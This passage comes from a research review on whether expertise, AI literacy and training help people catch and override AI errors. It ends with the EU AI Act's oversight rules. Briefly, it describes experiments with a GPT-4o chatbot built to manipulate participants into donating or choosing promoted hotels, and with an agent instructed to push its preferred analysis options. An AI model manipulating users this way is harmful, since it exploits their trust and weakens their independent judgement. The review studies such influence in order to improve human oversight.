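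Eleven further analysts chose to work without the agent. Six of their 11 analyses (55%) contained serious errors in method or programming, compared with three of the 50 (6%) done with the agent. They also took longer, a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. These analysts were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the others in skill or familiarity with the tools. But the large gap suggests that rejecting the agent altogether would have been a poor way to protect one's independence.

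The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance normally stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result, so registering late weakens that safeguard. The delay matters little for the main finding, which is too large to depend on a subtle choice of analysis.

A more serious limitation is that the agent had instructions to take a side, and an ordinary agent might present the options more evenly. But when the researchers ran an agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Many analysts using the same agent could therefore reach the same conclusion by accepting its defaults, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

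### Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the AI

Expertise best protects people from AI errors when they could have answered the question well themselves and do enough of the work to notice that they disagree with the AI. The radiologists could answer well on their own more often than other doctors, and they corrected more errors. The tutors were no better than lay people at judging praise, so being professionals only made them more willing to disagree. Many of the analysts had not formed a view of their own by the time they saw the agent's.

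The X-ray study illustrates how knowledge of a subject helps. Wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases where the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, places where people reading X-rays are known to miss things. A doctor who has learned to check these places can find the problem whatever the AI says, even if she knows nothing about how the AI works.

Checking an AI's work takes time. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. People who delegated more finished more of the test, but their solutions were more likely to be invalid. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and finished less of the test as a result. The study is too small to establish how large the difference is, but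 it shows that experts may have to finish less work in order to use their knowledge. Employers who reward people for how much they finish may discourage the checking that makes their expertise valuable.

Anthropic's economic research on Claude Code found that people who knew the subject of their project succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings, but programming skill did not bring the same advantage. These patterns come from ordinary use, so subject experts may also have chosen projects that were easier for them.

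Knowledge of the AI helps in a different way, by showing people where to look for errors. A doctor may know that a model often confuses two diseases without being able to tell them apart herself. She would know when to ask a specialist, but couldn't correct the model on her own. A specialist who can tell the diseases apart but trusts the model completely may never look closely enough to notice its mistake. Professional experience doesn't necessarily teach people where an AI makes errors. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

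None of these experiments varied both specialist knowledge and knowledge of AI. Gaube and colleagues compared specialists with other doctors but did not train anyone to use AI, while Qazi and colleagues studied only doctors who had this training. Separating the effects would require specialists and non-specialists, with half of each group randomly assigned to learn about the AI, and enough right and wrong advice to measure both correct and mistaken overrides.

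## Does knowing more about AI help people reject its errors?

Studies of whether people who understand AI catch more of its mistakes get different results depending on what they count as knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from comparing people who already differ in how much they know, as measured by a test, their own rating of their understanding, or how much they have used AI. The same person can score high on one measure and low on another. A student who has used ChatGPT every day for two years may consider herself an expert without knowing what training data is, while an engineer who could explain it may never have seen a chatbot invent a citation.

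### Less knowledge, more enthusiasm

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI tended to be keener to use it. The pattern appeared in data from 27 countries and, with one important exception, in six further studies with about 4,700 people. Of 301 online participants, 64% expected the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

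Two multiple-choice tests measured AI literacy, one with 25 questions and one with 17. In one question, test-takers identify which of four things doesn't use AI (a basic calculator), and in another, how supervised learning algorithms learn (from labelled data). The longer test also covers passwords and the privacy of health records. Neither test covers when a chatbot is likely to make something up, so a high score doesn't mean that someone knows how AI fails.

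In one study, 234 students rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not at all to handing in its work unchanged. Students who answered ten more questions correctly on a test of AI knowledge rated their use about half a point lower. In another study of 401 people, those with lower test scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

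The comparison between countries is weaker evidence. In a country with ten times the AI literacy score, agreement with statements such as that AI makes life easier was about 20 percentage points lower, or about 13 points lower after adjusting for life expectancy, education and income. But the score counts things like AI-related job titles and programming activity, which are poor measures of what the average citizen knows.

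Tully and her colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a love poem without feelings may find the program magical and want to use it. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower scores saw AI as more magical and felt more awe. They also feared it more and thought it less capable of tasks such as driving a car or writing a news article.

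This complicates the idea that people defer to AI because they think it is competent. People who knew less about AI rated its abilities lower but were more willing to use it. Perceived competence probably still mattered, because the link between low literacy and willingness grew stronger when the researchers adjusted for fear and beliefs about capability. Other influences must have outweighed it. Seeing AI as magical may be only one of them. In a study of 1,006 Americans, it statistically accounted for about 10–30% of the link, though magic and awe together accounted for at least half in the study of 1,000.

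The exception was a study that asked some participants about tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and others about tasks that don't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. People who scored lower on AI knowledge were keener than higher scorers to use AI for the first kind of task and less keen to use it for the second. Those who knew more about AI therefore distinguished more sharply between tasks, which is closer to what a user needs than a general liking or dislike of AI.

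But careless answers could produce the same pattern. People who rush through a survey do badly on the test and may also rate every task near the middle of the scale, which looks like enthusiasm for AI if attentive people mostly prefer a human. Someone guessing on the 17-question test would get about four right. According to the published coefficients, people with that score would rate the two kinds of task less than 0.1 points apart on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.17 points for people with an average score. The study excluded people who failed attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it may exaggerate the link.

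None of these studies measured overrides. Suppose two people each have 100 questions, and the AI they use is wrong 20% of the time. One asks it 20 questions and accepts every answer, so she accepts 4 wrong answers. The other asks it 80 and catches half of its mistakes, so she accepts 8. The second person is more receptive to AI and better at overriding it, but she still accepts more wrong answers.

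### Knowing a little

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, classified aircraft as friendly or enemy. They then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether each recommendation was right.

The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overrate it, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. This prediction draws on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate themselves. The researchers measured three kinds of background. Familiarity was whether participants had heard about AI from friends, the news or elsewhere. Knowledge was their score on two quiz questions. Experience covered programming and using applications they recognised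 as AI. The table gives the statistical models' estimates of how often people would change their answer after an AI's recommendation.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Tested knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The answer depends on how knowledge is measured. People who had heard the most about AI switched slightly more often than people who had heard nothing, while those with the highest quiz scores switched less often than those with the lowest.

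The rise at low levels of background is better supported than the fall at high levels. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the high end of the quiz curve is based on very few participants. The 16% figure for the combined measure appears to be for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. By the same formula, someone with the highest actual score, 0.86, would switch about 19% of the time, almost exactly as often as someone with no background.

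How often people switched also doesn't show whether the advice they followed was right, but another analysis comes closer to measuring judgement. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that replaced a wrong answer with a right one rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. Better judgement would have this effect, but the measure leaves out people who rightly kept their first answer. It also depends on how often first answers were wrong, since people who make more mistakes have more to correct.

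### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports a later experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, did the same task. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets scored 0.41 on the combined measure of AI background, and the civilians 0.25. On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians in 9.0%.

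AI knowledge doesn't seem to explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians. After adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI, age and sex, the researchers found that being a cadet predicted who followed wrong advice, but AI background did not. The cadets differed in other ways that could explain this. They were much better at the task, with 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the civilians, and practice scores may not capture all of that advantage. They also took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, and had received military training.

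It is also unclear whether the cadets were more selective or just more attached to their first answers. They changed their answers after 14% of all recommendations, compared with 23% for the civilians. The paper reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure appears to include cases in which the AI agreed with a right answer and the person had no reason to change it, because the number of trials matches the total number of AI recommendations on the easier aircraft. If so, the figure doesn't show that the cadets avoided more errors without also rejecting more right advice.

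### Thinking one knows about AI

Self-rated knowledge seems to be an even poorer guide. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that Aalto University described. The 246 participants had to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once on each of 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They solved 13.0 on average but thought they had solved 16.5. They overrated the AI by a similar amount, estimating that it would have solved 17.7 alone, when it averaged 13.7 over 100 attempts.

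After working on the problems, participants rated themselves on 31 statements about their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their ability to apply it. The table shows how these ratings correlated with participants' performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Only the correlations of 0.13 or more are statistically significant.

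| Self-rated literacy | Overestimating one's score | Average confidence | Problems solved | Telling one's right answers from wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Practical application | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

People who rated their AI literacy highly were more confident, but they solved no more problems and were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Everyone was fairly poor at this. Participants would have been more confident in one of their right answers than in one of their wrong ones about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

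Fernandes and colleagues conclude that people with higher AI literacy judge their own performance less accurately. Only the ratings of technical understanding clearly support this, and they explain about 4% of the variation in how much people overestimated themselves. Some people may simply rate themselves generously on everything, which would link these ratings with overestimation even if knowledge of AI had no effect. The pattern was similar in a second study, which offered 452 people money for accurate self-assessment.

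The results show that believing one knows a lot about AI doesn't protect against its errors, but they don't show that this belief makes people accept more errors. If people with higher ratings had accepted more wrong answers without gaining anything in return, they should have solved fewer problems, and they did not. Boyes (2025), in an article based on this research, therefore goes beyond the evidence in listing over-reliance as a tendency of AI-literate users.

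Students' accounts of their own writing suggest that knowledge may affect how people use AI more than how much they use it. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students at an American university and sorted them into four groups: strategic (34%), instrumental (31%), dialogic (30%) and dependent (4.5%). Strategic users are deliberate and critical. One might draft a paragraph herself and ask the AI whether it is coherent, while a dependent user might start by asking the AI what to argue. AI literacy predicted which group students belonged to, while their beliefs about AI's value and their own ability to use it predicted how heavily they relied on it.

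The evidence is correlational and self-reported. Part of the link may come from overlapping definitions, since the literacy questions covered evaluating AI and critical evaluation also defines a strategic user. The dependent group contained only about 17 students. The survey also did not test whether students would reject wrong advice.

Hossain also found that strategic users had the lowest scores on the survey's measures of success. He attributes this to questions that asked what students achieved with AI, so that a student who wrote a good essay with little help from AI would score badly. A measure of AI skill based on what people achieve with AI could similarly penalise those who reject its output.

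### Does practice help?

An Anthropic analysis of Claude Code use, reproduced in the Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), offers some evidence about the role of experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without asking permission. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users did this in about 20% of sessions.

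Anthropic interprets these figures as a change of strategy. Beginners tend to approve each action before the agent takes it, while experienced users let it work and step in when they see a need. The Decoder is more skeptical, saying that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, because the interruption rate nearly doubles but rises by only four interruptions per 100 turns.

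The figures don't separate corrective overrides from other interruptions. A user may stop the agent because it has made a mistake, but also because she has changed her mind or wrongly thinks it is on the wrong track. People who keep using a coding agent may also differ from those who give up after a few sessions, and they may give it harder work that needs more correction.

Users may lose less oversight than it seems when they stop approving every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that many do so by reflex. Anthropic was arguing for fewer requests, and the figure alone doesn't prove that users approve by reflex, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 were harmful. On several of Anthropic's plans, Claude Code now skips most of these requests by default, so letting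 it do so is no longer a clear sign that a user has chosen to trust it.

Other evidence suggests that using AI more doesn't by itself teach people to check it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports on a three-wave study of problem-solving in which participants became less confident that they could verify AI's answers as they used it more. The gap between how well they thought they were doing and how well they actually did also widened, especially on complex problems, which suggests that their lower confidence didn't come from learning how hard checking is. The problems also became more complex over the study, so increased AI use may not have caused these changes.

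### What comes with AI knowledge

People who know more about AI also tend to know more about other things. In Tully and colleagues' study of 401 people, scores on a test of AI knowledge correlated at 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. They may well reason better too, and Shaw and Nave found that people with higher intelligence scores followed fewer of a chatbot's wrong answers.

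Knowledge of AI could appear to help people reject its errors even if it had no effect, because people who know more about AI may also reason better. Suppose good reasoners catch 60% of an AI's errors and poor reasoners catch 20%, regardless of what they know about AI. If three quarters of the people who know a lot about AI are good reasoners, but only a quarter of those who know little are, the first group will catch 50% of errors and the second 30%, and teaching the second group about AI would not close that gap.

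Differences in how people use AI could also hide a real benefit of understanding it. People who understand AI may use it for harder problems, where its errors are more difficult to spot, and so catch no more of them than people who only ask it easy questions. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since someone embarrassed by an AI's mistake may then read about how it works.

Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they measure them well. Studies of courses that try to raise AI literacy, such as the one in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), can avoid this problem if they assign participants at random.

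## Does training people on an AI's failures improve their overrides?

Random assignment makes trained and untrained people alike, on average, in everything except the training. Even then, a course about an AI's failures may only make people suspicious of everything the AI produces, rather than teach them to recognise those failures.

Suspicion of an AI can by itself lower accuracy, because people may override more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. An increase in overrides of wrong answers is therefore not enough to show that training has worked.

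Ibrahim and colleagues say that even skilled professionals rely too much on AI systems, partly because they are taught little about where those systems make mistakes. Researchers have tried to teach people about these mistakes in ways ranging from one-line warnings to lessons on the particular cases a system gets wrong. The most specific lessons have had the most encouraging results, but few experiments have tested them.

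### Warnings and short lessons

The shortest form of training is a warning, such as "This AI is wrong 20% of the time." This wording can make people less likely to follow wrong advice than "This AI is right 80% of the time", although both contain the same information. Neither identifies which answers are wrong, so a warning can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it makes them check more carefully.

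A longer explanation doesn't necessarily work better. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this rate. According to a University of Warwick summary of the study, students who had read the text also rejected more of the right recommendations. The text therefore seems to have increased harmful overrides without clearly increasing corrective ones.

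Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, concluded that brief lessons on machine learning can help some people rely on a model more appropriately, if the lessons take a suitable form. An earlier experiment of theirs, described by He and colleagues, suggests what that form might be. A short session taught people that a model's accuracy can differ between types of data. Afterwards, they relied less on wrong advice about cases unlike those the model had learned from. The lesson was still general, but it gave people a reason to doubt the model more in some cases than in others.

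### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a more active lesson of about 15 minutes. The researchers recruited 313 American adults online and randomly assigned them either to play a language model in training or to watch an 11-minute video about the history of AI. The role-players first predicted the next word in a text, then imitated example answers, and finally chose between pairs of answers to earn a higher reward. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or exceeded limits on the interaction, 141 role-players and 133 video watchers remained.

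Everyone then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o that tried to influence them. One version asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, and another asked for money for no particular cause. A third helped people choose a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured". Participants knew they would not pay real money.

Compared with watching the video, the role-play reduced people's odds of complying with the chatbot by 42%. If half of the people who watched the video complied, about 37% of those who did the role-play would. The estimate is imprecise, because the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of 1% to 66%.

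Agreement fell in all three versions, so people became more resistant to both the charity and the chatbot with no cause. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like general resistance but also see signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the role-play offered the charity more ($72 on average, versus $63) and the other chatbot less ($43, versus $61). These averages are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who refused. If the role-play put off people who would have made small donations, the average donation would rise even if nobody had become more generous.

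It is also unclear whether people resisted because they understood AI better. The role-play raised their ratings of their own AI literacy, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The role-play included examples of manipulative text and had participants produce persuasive messages. It may have worked mainly by teaching people about persuasion, which would help them resist a chatbot that uses persuasive tactics but not one that has simply made a mistake.

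### A school workshop

The workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* was longer and more practical. For two hours, pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. They also practised judging prompts and answers on topics unrelated to the later test.

Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that pupils could use or replace. Three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the researchers did not tell the pupils this.

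| | Poor prompts rejected | Good prompts rejected | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the workshop | 48.5% | 25.6% | 0.53 |
| Did not attend | 33.3% | 20.8% | 0.28 |

The workshop group rejected more of both good and poor prompts, though only the difference for poor prompts was statistically significant. Their average d′ was higher, but this could be due to chance. Their responses to the chatbot's answers are stronger evidence of better judgement. Whether they thought an answer was correct depended more on the quality of the prompt. When they had accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils.

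The workshop may also have reduced the harm from mistaken rejections. Pupils who had not attended scored about 4.3 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt than when they used it. Those who had attended scored no lower when they replaced one, perhaps because they had learned to write a decent prompt themselves. Training can therefore improve results by helping people find a good alternative to what they reject, even if they are no better at deciding what to reject. Overall, the workshop group scored 11.4 out of 20 and the others 10.3.

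The comparison wasn't fully randomised, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test, which could have made the groups less alike. The suggested prompts came from the worksheet, not the chatbot, so pupils who rejected one were not overriding the AI.

### An overview for consultants

Training people to use an AI well may even make them worse at noticing when it is wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on a business case that the researchers designed to be beyond the ability of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Figures in a spreadsheet seemed to support one answer, but details in a set of interviews supported another.

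Consultants working without AI chose the right answer about 84% of the time, compared with about 70% for those with GPT-4 and about 60% for those given both GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it. With roughly 125 people in each group, the ten-point difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the training certainly didn't produce a large improvement.

One possible explanation is that the overview dealt largely with writing effective prompts. People who learn to get better answers from a tool may come to expect good answers on every task, including those it can't do. The experiment didn't isolate this effect, and the overview may also have changed how much work people handed over.

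The 20-hour course that the doctors in Pakistan took did not stop wrong recommendations from misleading them either. But the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the newsletter AI-Rx goes too far in concluding that better education isn't the solution.

### Experiencing errors

None of this training showed people the errors of the system they were about to use. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing such errors helps. Its 24 participants trained to supervise a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while others only learned that the aid could fail.

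The participants who had experienced failures later checked more of the relevant information before they accepted a diagnosis. This is promising because checking that information can help people tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, which simply overriding more often cannot do. But the training did not entirely prevent people from following wrong diagnoses, and the sample was very small.

Later experiments used tasks where the AI's answers are harder to check. In the 2023 experiment by He and colleagues, 249 participants answered two sets of six logic questions. Between the sets, about half of them received a tutorial of four more questions, two of which the AI got wrong. After each one, they learned the right answer and, if they had chosen another, read why theirs was wrong. The other participants answered the same four questions without feedback. On the final six questions, the tutorial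 had no significant effect on accuracy or on how people used the AI's advice.

He and colleagues suspected that the tutorial had helped some people and harmed others, so they looked separately at people in the tutorial group who had overestimated their scores on the first six questions and those who had underestimated them.

| | Overestimators, before → after | Underestimators, before → after |
|---|---|---|
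| Right final answers | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

The tutorial appears to have helped people who overestimated themselves and harmed those who underestimated themselves. He et al. suggest that the second group learned they were better than they had thought, and then felt superior to the AI.

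But a useless tutorial could produce the same table, because luck affects which group people fall into. Someone who did unusually well on the first six questions was more likely to count as an underestimator, and her next score would probably be lower. The reverse is true of someone who did unusually badly. The table includes only people who took the tutorial, so we can't use it to separate the lesson's effect from this return to normal. The overall comparison with people who had no tutorial is more reliable, and it showed no benefit.

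### Debugging an AI

A more demanding exercise also failed. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. The AI, based on the language model BERT, highlighted the words that most influenced its verdict. It was right on eight of the ten reviews participants judged before the exercise and eight of the ten they judged after it.

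In between, 177 participants debugged the AI on eight more reviews. They corrected highlights that seemed misleading and decided whether the verdict was right, then saw which corrections they had missed and whether the verdict was right. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without this feedback. The table shows how the debugging group performed before and after the debugging.

| | Before | After |
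|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Kept a wrong first answer when the AI was right | 62% | 70% |
| Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Before the exercise, people kept their first answer about equally often whether the AI's conflicting advice was correct or incorrect. Afterwards, they rejected correct advice more often and incorrect advice slightly less often. Overall, they became more reluctant to follow the AI but no better at choosing when to reject its advice.

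The decline was small, and the groups that did the debugging did not differ significantly from the one that didn't. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the experiment, so some may have been tired by the end. The exercise did not produce the improvement the researchers had expected.

One possible reason is that the AI was wrong on half of the eight reviews in the exercise, compared with one in five of the others, so participants saw an unfairly bad sample of its work. The 2023 tutorial had a similar flaw, since half of its advice was wrong, compared with a third in the rest of the experiment. Anyone designing a course about failures has to choose between showing them as rarely as they occur, which takes a long time, and showing them more often, which can make the AI look worse than it is.

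Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy barely changed, however. They thought it had been right on about 6.0 of the ten reviews before the exercise and 5.9 after it, when the true figure was eight both times. So a lower opinion of its average accuracy doesn't easily explain why they followed it less. He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people less willing to rely on it. Among those who debugged the worst examples first, the share who switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong fell from 43% to 29%. But the order of the examples made no significant difference when the researchers compared the groups directly.

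The second reason, which seems more important, is that the researchers chose at random which of the AI's verdicts in the exercise would be wrong, so participants could learn that it made mistakes but not predict where. Anthis and colleagues did use errors with a pattern, placing them on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. But they measured how much people would pay to use the tool, not whether people would know which of its diagrams to reject.

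### Describing where an AI fails

The alternative is to tell people where the AI tends to fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people who detected fake reviews and classified satellite images and birds. Participants read descriptions of how well the AI performed on particular kinds of cases. Unlike general suspicion, these descriptions could raise accuracy both by helping people notice the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were.

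In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out that the experiment simulated the AI systems and their behaviour, so its researchers knew exactly what to describe. Real users seldom have this advantage, because somebody must first find out where a real AI fails. Mozannar and colleagues developed a method for finding these failures and turning them into lessons.

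The method starts with records of how people perform a task without the AI and of when they choose to use its answer. A program then represents each case as a point in a mathematical space, with similar cases close together. Pictures of empty motorways at night, for example, should form a cluster.

Next, the program searches this space for regions where a simple rule would improve on people's current habits. The rule is either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. The value of a rule is

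gain = errors people now make in the region − errors they would make by following the rule

Suppose a region contains 100 images, of which the AI gets 90 right and people alone get 70 right. If people use the AI on a random fifth of these images, they get about 74 right and make 26 errors. A rule to always use the AI would reduce that to 10 errors, a gain of 16. Take another region where the AI gets only half of the images right, but people already ignore it. A rule to ignore it would gain nothing, even though the AI is much worse there. The method therefore targets regions where people rely on the AI too much or too little, which are not always the regions where the AI fails most.

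The search also rejects regions that are too small to be worth a lesson or too large to be informative. It favours regions where one rule is right for most cases, because a lesson with many exceptions would be hard to apply.

A language model then describes each region in words. It sees descriptions of 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside, and writes a first version. The program looks for cases that this version gets wrong, such as an image outside the region that fits the description well, and the language model writes another version. In one example, the first version mentioned motorways at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather. It left out that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the program found a busy city street at night that fit the description, the language model added uncongested roads.

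Finally, people learn the rules. For each region, they try one example with the AI's help and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the region's description and recommended rule, see how accurate people and the AI are there, and can look through more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they answered wrong.

An earlier version of the training asked people to describe the regions for themselves. Only half did so accurately, and they later performed significantly better than the rest. This is a reason to give people the description as well as the examples, although those who described the regions accurately may have been better at the task anyway.

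### Why it worked on one task and not another

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. In one, people looked for traffic lights in 20 blurred photos of roads, with help from an image-recognition system. In the other, they answered 15 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5, a very old OpenAI model. The table shows the share of correct answers.

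| | Traffic lights | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. They also led participants to press the button to accept the AI's answer on 25.5% of images instead of 16.5%. Greater use alone can't explain the improvement, because people and the AI were about equally accurate. Accepting the AI's answer on more images chosen at random would have left accuracy at about 79%. Participants must have chosen better when to use the AI, or become better at finding traffic lights themselves.

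The experiment doesn't clearly separate these two possibilities. Another group practised with feedback on examples from regions that an older method had found, but never read descriptions or rules. They scored 80.4%, which is not clearly different from either 77.2% or 82.6%. Mozannar and colleagues take this result as evidence that familiarity with the task was not the only cause of the improvement. They may be right, but practice could still account for a good part of the improvement. The paper doesn't report how often people overrode right and wrong answers, which would help settle the question.

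Teaching people to do the task better is a reasonable aim in its own right. The tutorials in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* taught people the patterns a model had learned for detecting deceptive reviews. They helped only to a limited extent. One reason, according to the paper, is that they failed to establish proper trust in the model's predictions.

On the multiple-choice questions, the lessons had no detectable effect. One of the two explanations Mozannar and colleagues offer is that GPT-3.5 was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, so there were fewer cases in which people should have ignored it. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, then when only one of the two was right, it would have been the person 49% of the time on the traffic lights but only 29% on the multiple-choice questions. A rule to ignore the AI is useful only if it picks out questions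 on which the person is more likely than the AI to be right.

The other explanation is that people already had good clues about when to doubt GPT-3.5. Its explanations sometimes included a statement that the question could not be answered from the information given. Such a statement is more helpful than a rule about a whole group of questions because it appears with the specific answer that people should doubt. Untrained participants also did slightly better than the AI alone, which would be surprising if they had no idea when to override it.

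A third possibility is that people learned most of what they needed to know without the lessons. Everyone, including those who had no lessons, first saw a summary of the AI's accuracy and people's own, and the best policy on this task was usually to follow the AI. The sample was also small, so the lessons could have raised accuracy by about four points without the experiment detecting it.

Reminding people of the rules during the task didn't help. Some participants who had taken the traffic-light lessons also saw the recommended rule beside each relevant image. They accepted the AI's answer on 66.5% of images, compared with 25.5% for participants who had only taken the lessons. They got 79.9% right, about the same as the AI alone, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups of participants could be due to chance. On the multiple-choice questions, people who saw the rules without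 lessons got 69.8% right, about five percentage points less than people who saw no rules, and took about six seconds longer per question. A rule that is right for most cases in a region is wrong for some, and people who follow it automatically may stop looking for the exceptions.

### When the AI changes

Nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, while Mozannar and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and both of He's teams tested people in the same session as the training. A participant who has just read that an AI struggles with a certain kind of image has had little time to forget it.

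What people learn about an AI's failures can become wrong when the AI is updated, even if they remember it well. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, show that an update can make an AI more accurate but its users less accurate, by introducing errors they have not learned to expect.

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. A user has learned to recognise the 20 it gets wrong and always answers those correctly herself, so together they score 100. An update then fixes 15 of the 20 failures but introduces 10 new ones among the cases she has learned to accept. The AI is now right on 85 cases, but if she keeps following her old rules, she accepts the 10 new errors and the joint score falls to 90. She also continues to override the 15 answers that are now right. This takes effort but doesn't change the score here, because she answers those cases correctly. If she sometimes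 got them wrong, the score would fall further.

Lessons about a particular model's failures have had the best results so far, but they also need replacing most often. A rule about the subjects on which GPT-3.5 did badly is of no use to someone working with a model from 2026, and could easily mislead her. General lessons are less likely to go out of date, because the advice to check a citation or work out a sum independently doesn't depend on which model produced the answer.

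Developers could repeat Mozannar and colleagues' method after each update, since a program does the searching and a language model writes the descriptions. But they would need new records of when people rely on the updated AI and whether it is right. Collecting them is feasible for a hospital that uses one system to read one kind of scan, but would be much harder for a chatbot that people use for thousands of tasks.

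The method also finds only failures on the kinds of cases in its records. According to *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, people might be more likely to correct a model when new cases differ from those it was trained on. Lessons based on old cases don't cover the model's errors on these new ones, so people need to know the subject well enough to notice those errors without help.

### What European law requires

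The European Union's AI Act uses training as one way to prevent over-reliance on AI. As adopted in 2024, its Article 4 required organisations that provide or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and national governments encourage organisations to do so.

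The Act's provisions on high-risk systems, which don't apply yet, are more specific. Article 14 requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' capabilities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

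Of these requirements, awareness of automation bias has the least experimental support. It is a general warning, and someone who knows that people tend to follow machines too readily still doesn't know which outputs to reject. Understanding a system's limitations could help more, as long as overseers learn which kinds of cases it gets wrong and are retrained when it changes.

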